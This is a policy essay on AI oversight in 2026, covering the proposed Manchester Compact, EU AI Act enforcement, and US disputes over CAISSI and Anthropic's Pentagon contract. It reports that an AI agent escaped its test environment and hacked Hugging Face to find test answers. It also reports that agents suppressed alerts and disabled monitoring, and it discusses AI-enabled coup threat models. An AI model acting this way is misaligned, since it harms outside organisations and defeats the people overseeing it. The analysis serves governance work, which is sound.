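Britain wants to lead the next attempt at a wider agreement. In September 2026 Burnham presented the country as an "honest broker" for a global deal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he named the proposed deal the "Manchester Compact". He hopes to agree it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The summit will be in Manchester in November 2027, according to Barker (2026) in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*.

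The Prime Minister's Office has set out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public hear about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good, serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

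The announcement does not explain how one country would check that another was complying. It mentions no compute threshold, chip register or inspections, and doesn't say who would judge a dispute. The independent experts would check developers, not governments, so they might never examine a model that a defence ministry trained itself. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could help them test models they can already obtain but would not help them find a model that a rival had kept secret.

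Some of the guardrails would be easier to verify than others. Countries could compare the incident reports they receive, or let a foreign institute test their companies' models. An inspector cannot establish whether AI is "a force for good". It would also be dangerous to leave "bad actors" undefined in an agreement between governments, because some governments would apply the phrase to their own dissidents.

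The G20 is an awkward place to negotiate chip monitoring. It has no inspectors and works by consensus. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is not a member, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, has no permanent seat of its own. But the United States and China both belong, and Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico story, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

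Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that British ministers want an international agreement before dedicated legislation, although some in parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home. Waiting avoids passing a British law that conflicts with whatever the G20 decides. But it weakens Burnham's position, because he would be asking other governments to accept checks on their developers while AISI still can't demand access to a model.

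As a modest first step, G20 members could exchange lists of their largest data centres, giving each one's owner, power supply and approximate number of chips. Barnett recommends that the United States and China share such information to build trust. Most of these sites are already visible in satellite images, so the lists would reveal few secrets. Each country could check the others' lists against its own images and sales records. Any large omission would help it judge how far to trust that country's next promise.

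## Enforcement from investigation to penalty

An audit, an incident report or a missing batch of chips may alert a regulator to a problem, but the regulator still has to prove a breach and make the company act. The EU's detailed procedure for doing this has applied since 2 August 2026 to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

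### How the EU would investigate a slanted chatbot

Signatories of the EU code must assess harmful manipulation, so the AI Office would have grounds to investigate if it suspected that a popular chatbot quietly favoured one political party and that the developer knew this but left it out of its Model Report. The European Commission takes the formal decisions.

| Step | Power in the AI Act | Company's rights | Time limit |
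|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Article 91 | To know the purpose and legal basis | Set in each request |
| Demand for access to the model | Article 92 | To know the reasons and object to outside experts | Set in each demand |
| Formal proceedings | Article 101 | To see the evidence and answer preliminary findings | At least 21 days to answer |
| Corrective measures | Article 93 | To offer binding commitments | None fixed |
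| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Article 93 | To be heard in a dialogue, if the AI Office opens one | None fixed |
| Fine | Article 101 | To go to the EU's Court of Justice | Five years from the breach, or up to ten if the investigation continues |

When the Commission requests information under Article 91, it must say what it wants and warn the company that misleading answers can lead to a fine. In a case about political risks, it would probably ask for the company's own tests of how its model answers political questions. Lawyers may reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for anything they leave out.

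If the reply isn't enough, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to run its own tests on the model. It can also test the model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes the access it can demand, including the model's weights, its source code and whatever access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the testers do, a protection that METR's researchers, who work on company laptops, don't have.

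The Commission must open formal proceedings before it can fine a company. It can use its other powers without them, so a company may have to hand over its model before there is a case against it. After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the company can see the documents behind them and reply in up to 50 pages. The company's outside lawyers and experts can usually read the rest of the file without redactions, but they can't share its contents with the company. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* quotes a recital that gives developers further procedural rights, taken from an earlier EU regulation.

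Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to correct the slant, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask for measures against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The developer can also propose a remedy, and the Commission may make that remedy binding and take no further action.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover (sales) in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must take into account any commitments the company made under the code. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to provide information or access. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a company takes some risk by challenging one.

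The procedure may be too slow for the slanted chatbot, because even if each step took only a month, the election could be over before the developer changed anything. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if it has initial evidence of a breach and there is a risk of serious damage to the public interest. But suspending a popular chatbot three weeks before an election would look like interference, especially to the party the chatbot favoured.

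Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that enforcement may also be delayed when the system under investigation is an AI agent. The AI Office shares enforcement with national authorities, and agents make it harder to tell which authority should act.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers came from two escapes in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI announced that an AI agent had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to KQED, the models behind the agent exploited an unknown flaw and moved through OpenAI's research computers until they reached one connected to the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test they were taking, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had also reached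 the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations.

Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said its requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions include whether models run in environments they can't escape.

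In early December the case was still at this first step. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies to its questions, which included whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

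The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to claim that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. A Commission official, speaking anonymously, replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Hugging Face breach affected customers in the EU.

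The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. This is a good argument for having a rule, but a court will ask whether the Act already contains one. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The open internet is surely the real world, but nobody at OpenAI chose to test the agent there. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, which deals with medical AI, finds that the boundary between laboratory research and real-world use is blurred. It warns that developers could exploit this, for example by feeding live data into a simulated environment.

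Bloomberg's sources suggested instead that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would then not have to show that an escape amounts to a release, but it would still have to overcome the exemption.

These incidents concern security and people's control of AI. Nobody was trying to seize political power, and OpenAI's models were looking for test answers. But the legal dispute matters a great deal for exclusive access, because if the Act applies only once a model is on the market, a company that keeps its best model for itself may never have to answer to the AI Office about it.

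### California's law and California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken OpenAI to court over the Hugging Face breach, but SB 53, the state's AI safety law, was little help when it happened. The state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill.

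Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, for example when a developer fails to publish or update its safety framework (Steptoe, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*). Whistleblowers can also sue, but they can win only court orders and legal fees (Regulatory Oversight, *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements*, 2025). They would have to seek compensation for lost pay under another law.

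In February 2026, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called The Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", according to Fortune (2026). The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but did not say whether it would investigate.

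The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Bonta was by then building his office's expertise through an AI oversight programme. In August he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and at the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced the lawsuit in November.

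The suit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of being a "public nuisance", an old legal category for conduct that endangers or obstructs the public. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also cites OpenAI's report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

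A nuisance claim is more flexible than SB 53 because it doesn't require 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. It is also less predictable, because a judge has to decide whether an old doctrine covers the testing of AI models, and appeals could take years. The deception claim may be more useful for political risks. If a company publicly promised that no executive could secretly change its models, and an auditor found that one had, the state could sue over the false promise even if no law specifically banned secret loyalties.

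*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, by trusting companies to design their own safety practices and giving officials ways to verify their claims. By that standard, the lack of fines in these cases doesn't mean the law has failed, and the missing incident report is more worrying. Much of what officials first learned about the year's best-known AI incident came from OpenAI's own announcement, and a less open company might have said nothing.

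Other American authorities are investigating. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August, and the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, reportedly demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Having several investigations makes it more likely that someone will find a breach, but a company may also have to answer similar questions repeatedly.

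### When a fine deters

A company that weighs costs against benefits will obey a rule if

*p* × *F* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that a regulator detects and proves the breach, *F* is the fine, and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

A company with an annual turnover of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion under the EU's 3% cap. If it has a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most $120 million. New York caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The table assumes a first violation in New York and, to avoid understating California's penalties, 20 separate violations there.

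| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine at a 10% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | $120 million |
| SB 53 | $20 million | $2 million |
| RAISE Act | $1 million | $100,000 |

The company sells $100,000 worth of products in about 80 seconds.

If the company skipped a month of safety tests, released a model early and sold 5% more that month as a result, the extra sales would come to about $167 million, more than the expected fine even in the EU. If better audits raised the chance of detection from 10% to 14%, the expected EU fine would rise to $168 million and roughly cancel the gain. In New York, the company would pay only $1 million even if detection were certain, so better monitoring could not raise the expected fine enough to offset the extra sales.

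The EU figure is a maximum, and the Commission must keep its fines proportionate. The cap is also based on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind the sales of a fast-growing company. If the company's sales had tripled in a year to $40 billion, the cap would be only $400 million and the expected fine $40 million.

Making a company give up its profits, as Bonta proposes, would add little deterrence if the company had a 10% chance of being caught, because it would keep the profits nine times out of ten. Adding this penalty to the EU's maximum fine would raise the largest gain the law could deter from $120 million to about $133 million.

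Companies also fear lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity, so a small fine can do more damage than the payment itself. Regulators have to impose some fines for this deterrent to work. Before the EU's enforcement powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use them firmly, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, expected the first three to six months to influence enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office's small enforcement staff to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

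### Bans, contracts and personal liability

A market ban can cost a company more than a fine. If the same company made a fifth of its sales in the EU, a ban there would cost it about $22 million in sales a day, and after 55 days the lost sales would match the maximum fine. Regulators would hesitate to ban a model that hospitals and businesses rely on. A ban also doesn't affect a model that the company uses only internally, so it is a poor remedy for exclusive access.

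Governments can also use their power as customers. An army or tax office could refuse to buy from a developer that fails an independent audit, without having to prove a breach in court. It could also specify in the contract who may change the model after delivery. These conditions are well suited to preventing an AI workforce loyal to one leader, because they apply before the software is in place. But they offer no protection if the officials who write the contract want such a workforce.

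Personal liability deals with a mismatch between who gains from a breach and who pays. The EU's fines fall on the company, and so mostly on its shareholders, whereas a secret loyalty would benefit its chief executive. If he owned 5% of a company that paid a $1.2 billion fine, his share would be $60 million. At a 10% chance of detection, his expected loss would be $6 million, which is unlikely to deter a billionaire.

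In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they ignored safety warnings and put children at risk, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Legislators could go further in holding executives personally responsible by making it a crime for them to lie to a regulator about who controls a model. Liability for honest mistakes would be riskier, because executives might stop putting their doubts in writing. METR's most useful finding about Anthropic's August risk report depended on a doubt the company had written down.

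### Deterring someone who expects to control the state

Someone who plans to take over a country won't be put off by a fine on his company. If he succeeds, he controls the regulator and the courts and never pays. If he fails, he probably faces a long prison sentence anyway, and the fine adds very little to that.

His decision depends much more on his chance of success, *s*. If *V* is how much he values power and *L* is how much he fears the punishment for failure, he goes ahead when

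*s* × *V* > (1 − *s*) × *L*

A plotter who values power ten times as much as he fears the punishment will try to seize it whenever his chance of success is above about 9%. Doubling the punishment raises that threshold only to about 17%. Real plotters don't calculate like this, and many overestimate their chances, which makes punishment an even weaker deterrent. Governments would do better to make success very unlikely.

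Fines can influence the people a chief executive would need to seize power with AI, even if they don't deter him. The company's directors, cloud provider and contractors don't expect to hold power themselves, and they could lose a lot of money over a missing log or an unapproved change to a model. Regulators should therefore punish such breaches even when nobody has been harmed. A board whose company has been fined for one gap in its records is more likely to question the chief executive about later ones.

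Prevention would require rules that apply before anyone hands over power to AI. No single person should be able to change whose orders a military or police model follows, and the leader should not be able to dismiss everyone who must approve a change. Independent testers should examine the exact version the army will use and its training records, and be able to block its use until they are satisfied. Aviation authorities already have a similar power over new airliners, which can't carry passengers without their approval. The army should also keep enough human soldiers and officers that carrying out an unlawful order still requires people who can refuse it.

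These rules would slow military purchases, and ministers would object most strongly during a crisis, when Forethought expects scrutiny to weaken. They would also need separate legislation in Europe, because the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

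## When the government is itself the political risk

Monitoring gives officials knowledge of the most powerful AI systems and leverage over the companies that build them. Forethought names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. A country could therefore build an excellent testing agency that reports to the person it most needs to check.

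The government already has considerable leverage over AI companies. In June 2026 the American government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. Officials worked with Anthropic on the models' security before the models returned to the market, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The government cited national security, but the same kind of order would work as well against a company whose chatbot had embarrassed the president.

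### Company influence, party control and surveillance

Monitoring can fail because companies influence the monitor, because the governing party controls it, or because officials use its records to watch citizens. These failures need different remedies. Making an agency independent of ministers, for example, does not stop companies from influencing testers who hope to work for them.

Companies can influence a monitor without bribing anyone. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the White House's framework for testing models. It was sensible to consult them because they know things that officials don't, but the public can't see what they asked for or what they got. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that technology companies were also offering the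 administration safety ideas to keep their federal contracts. In September Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. ABC News reported that his administration has not explained how it will check that they comply.

A governing party that controls a monitoring agency could quietly withhold a finding that the army's new model obeys illegal orders, or have the agency test only the models of a company whose owner funds the opposition. Either decision could look like the ordinary management of a small, overworked agency.

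The danger of surveillance comes mainly from the records that monitoring creates. Winter and Bullock are probably right that skill at testing models won't help a government oppress anyone, but a register of chips and cloud customers might. If it covered small customers, officials could see that a newspaper had rented 200 chips one week after receiving a large leak of tax files. Reports from employees are even more sensitive, because an engineer who tells a federal authority that a ministry's model favours the president has given her name to the government she is accusing.

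The best protection is to collect less data. A later majority could change a law that lets officials use chip records only to enforce AI rules, and the records would already exist. A register that starts at 1,000 chips would never include the newspaper. It would also miss a small cluster running a stolen model, which would weaken security.

### White House influence over CAISSI

White House officials gained influence over CAISSI during 2026. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two of them to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who heads the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration planned to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information.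 That month Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar".

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. ABC News reported that the head of CAISSI's parent institute was also serving as CAISSI's acting director.

The halt to published research came earlier. In June, officials including Cairncross told the unit to pause its public reports while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on The Wall Street Journal. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the government had signed agreements a month before to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The unit therefore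 stopped publishing its findings when it was due to test more companies' models.

The administration has given reasons for both changes. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the planned move. The pause in publishing came amid concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some people outside the administration also think being closer to the president could bring the unit more attention and money, which it badly needs.

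Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, and that politics could influence decisions about cybersecurity and bioweapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Some administration officials complained that the June order gave a new group work that CAISSI was already doing.

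There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. CAISSI was never very independent, since it has always belonged to a department whose secretary serves the president. The end of publication is probably more serious than the new reporting line. The federal agency that crash-tests cars is also part of the executive branch, but it publishes its data, so outsiders can check its conclusions. If a White House official softened a CAISSI report today, nobody outside the government would have anything to compare it with.

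### A testing framework that only companies can read

The executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets developers show the government their most capable models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Officials can then have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

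The White House said in August that it had finished the framework for this process, but it shared the contents only with participating companies. An official said the documents were unclassified, but that this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

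Some secrecy is justified, because a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. But the order classifies the testing process and the threshold, not the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that the framework was expected to set rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risk. Companies and governments routinely publish rules of this kind.

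The criticism has come from people who disagree about much else. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank usually hostile to regulation, complained that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the companies involved or who the trusted partners were. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* suggests, based on leaks, that the framework leaves out many of the main concerns about AI safety, though nobody outside the process can tell whether this criticism is fair.

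The framework also creates a limited form of exclusive access. For up to a month, a few officials could have a model that is better at hacking than anything their opponents can use. A month is very little time to plan a coup, but if developers released a covered model every month, the government would almost always have one that outsiders lacked. The order calls for rules on how officials may use the models. If the rules allow only testing, the danger is slight. The White House could publish that restriction and the list of trusted partners without helping hackers.

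### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The department wanted permission to use the model for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans, and months of negotiation failed.

On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a "supply-chain risk" and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. He added that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* found this hard to reconcile with the rest of the announcement. If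 Anthropic was too dangerous for any contractor to deal with, the department presumably should not have kept using it for months.

Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But Hegseth argued that the company's limits could compromise military operations, and Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating its military policy.

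Both sides have a point. Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and a company that can decide what an army's software will do has the kind of power this debate is about. But "any lawful purpose" is a weak limit where the law does not yet address what AI makes easy, as in the earlier example of a tax office auditing every donor to an opposition party. A legislature would be a better place to settle the question than a contract negotiation.

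Hegseth had relied on two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin paused the government's measures on 26 March. If the department was worried about its chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views and denied it due process. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's evidence for its actions as "slim". MeriTalk reported that she also left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

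The federal appeals court in Washington was much more sympathetic to the government. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military purchases during a war, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In September the court upheld the designation two to one and rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted a month earlier.

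| Government measure | Latest ruling |
|---|---|
| Designation under the Supply Chain Security Act | Washington appeals court upheld it, 25 September |
| Designation under a second law | Judge Lin struck it down, 27 August |
| Ban on use by all federal agencies | Judge Lin blocked it |
| Ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | Judge Lin blocked it |

*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported Anthropic's argument that the September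 decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

The September ruling could also cause trouble for law-following AI. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously Hegseth's fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and make military operations fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A model that refuses illegal orders might also stop in the middle of an operation, especially if it misjudges what is legal, so a defence secretary could plausibly treat it as a supply-chain risk. Congress could prevent this by requiring military AI to refuse specified orders, such as one to close the legislature. A supplier whose model refused them would then meet the government's requirements.

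Even a complete victory for Anthropic would protect citizens only a little, because the Pentagon could buy from a developer with no such limits. A company's refusal works only as long as every other capable supplier also refuses. The designation, which Anthropic says has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, gives other suppliers a strong reason not to refuse.

### Bengio's warnings about licences and public money

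Bengio warned in 2023 that licensing only a few laboratories could concentrate power, and that public research money might bring political demands. The American framework avoids compulsory licences but may still concentrate power, though to a lesser degree. A trusted partner that gets a new model early can find and fix flaws in its own software before its competitors can. Officials who help choose the partners can therefore do companies valuable favours, and a company that wants early access to future models has a reason not to criticise them.

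Anthropic's dispute shows how a government can use its budget to demand control over a technology, although it concerned purchases rather than research grants. Bengio proposed that several democracies negotiate the funding of his non-profit laboratories together, so that the laboratories could jointly rule out using AI to concentrate power. He also wanted their rules to forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. One president would then find it harder to attach conditions to the money. But the laboratories would also work closely with national security agencies, which would help deploy the defensive AI. Once an agency had its own copy, the laboratories' rules might not stop a president from using it against his critics.

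### How a determined leader would attack the safeguards

A fixed term would stop a president from quietly replacing a director who publishes bad news, but only if someone enforces it. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, is better protected because he serves a 15-year term and does not report to the president. An AI monitor inside that office would be much harder for a president to remove, although it would still need a legal right to examine the government's models.

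Independent funding for the agency matters as much as job security for its director, because a leader who can't dismiss the director can cut the agency's budget instead. CAISSI's $10 million a year would be easy to cut without much public notice. Congress could fund a monitor through a compulsory levy on large developers, at a rate fixed for several years. The monitor would then avoid annual budget fights without relying on any one company's goodwill. A leader with a loyal majority could still repeal the levy, but would have to do so in public.

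Oversight by several parties works only if the opposition can act alone. Suppose a committee has 15 members, eight of them from the governing party. If it needs a majority to demand documents about the army's AI, the leader can block every request by keeping his own members in line. If any five members can make the demand, the opposition can do so without votes from the governing party. The opposition might abuse this power to embarrass the government or leak secrets, so the committee would need secure premises and penalties for leaks.

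Courts can restrain a government, but not reliably or quickly. Lin paused the measures against Anthropic within four weeks, but the appeals court took 206 days from Hegseth's formal designation on 3 March to reach its judgment, and the designation survived. Judges often defer to the executive on national security, and a leader planning to misuse military AI would most likely cite national security as the reason. Lin did not accept that reason without evidence, writing that national security was "not a blank check" (quoted in Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals*). A tester who had lost her job for refusing to change a report probably could not afford to fight in two courts at once, as Anthropic did.

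Publication by default would reverse the current arrangement at CAISSI. The agency would publish each report after, say, 60 days unless an official persuaded a judge or an all-party committee to keep part of it secret. A determined leader would classify everything or ignore the deadline, but a fixed timetable would at least make missing reports noticeable. Noticing was not enough to restart CAISSI's reports, however. Congress began asking in August why they had stopped, and they had not resumed by November.

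Several monitors are harder to silence than one. Suppose a leader has an 80% chance of suppressing a damaging finding at any one institution. With five independent institutions, his chance of suppressing it at all of them is 33% (0.8^5). But this calculation fails if he can pressure them all through the same companies. In September, the White House showed this was possible when it asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's AISI. More monitors also don't help if none of them may examine the government. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois exclude risks from lawful federal activity, so three more monitors there add almost no protection against a president.

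### Rules for the state's own AI

Forethought proposes that government AI should not serve partisan interests, that armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers, and that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. These rules apply to how the government uses AI, whereas most of the monitoring described so far applies to developers.

The ban on partisan use is easy to evade, because a leader can describe almost anything as fraud prevention. Auditors should therefore check results as well as instructions. If 2% of all taxpayers face an audit but 9% of opposition donors do, the tax office should have to explain the difference to someone outside the government. To make that comparison, the auditors would need to match tax records with lists of donors, and the matched records would be dangerous to hold. They could do the matching on a secure system that releases only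 the percentages.

Buying from several suppliers protects an army better against a disloyal company than against a disloyal president. If three companies each supply a third of its robots, one chief executive's secret loyalty affects only that company's third. Even a third may be enough for a coup, since some coups have needed only a few battalions. A president who can order all three companies to put his commands first gains control of every robot. He could also drop any supplier that objected, so using several suppliers protects against him only if a law sets the same limits for all of them and protects them when they enforce those limits.

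The limit on any one person's command does the most to prevent an AI workforce loyal to one leader, but it is also the hardest to write. Nobody knows how many robots a coup would take, and the number depends on whether anyone else would resist. The US constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, so a court might strike down a strict limit on his authority. Congress could more safely use its control over funding and refuse to pay for military AI that operates inside the country unless the system requires approval from two officials, one of whom the president can't dismiss.

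Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that no one person could remove others, such as government oversight and technically enforced limits on use. This looks optimistic after the events of 2026. A developer can enforce its limits while the model runs on its own computers, but an army can insist on running the model itself, and the Pentagon has tried hard to punish a supplier for having any limits. Forethought argues more convincingly that leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, so a safeguard that makes success doubtful can work even if a determined leader could eventually remove it.

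The paper also argues that even powerful people should want these rules, because none of them knows who will control the most advanced AI. This argument is most persuasive before an election that either side could lose. A president who expects to stay in office, and already has early access to the best models, has much less reason to agree.

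## Political obstacles to passing and keeping monitoring laws

Laws that check how the state uses AI need the votes of the politicians they would restrain. Even laws that only monitor companies are hard to pass, although many American voters seem to want more control over AI.

### Why public support is not enough

According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll at the November 2026 midterms said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is weak evidence of support for monitoring. Exit polls leave out non-voters, and this figure combines AI with data centres, which people may dislike because of their electricity bills. A voter who loves AI could also call it a major factor.

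The local ballot measures are better evidence of which way opinion leans. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters went against data centres in 40 of 41. But those votes were about construction, and someone can oppose a data centre without having any view on audits. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, nevertheless took the midterms as support for AI guardrails, and argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them.

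A few well-organised opponents often defeat laws that the public supports. Suppose an audit law would cost five developers $20 million each and be worth $1 to each of 260 million adults. Its benefits would be more than twice its costs, but each company would have good reason to spend millions fighting it, while hardly anyone would contact a senator over $1.

Politicians also struggle to take credit for monitoring that works. If the prospect of an audit deters a chief executive from building a secret loyalty into a model, they have no event to mention in a campaign. After several years without an incident, legislators may see the auditors' funding as easy to cut.

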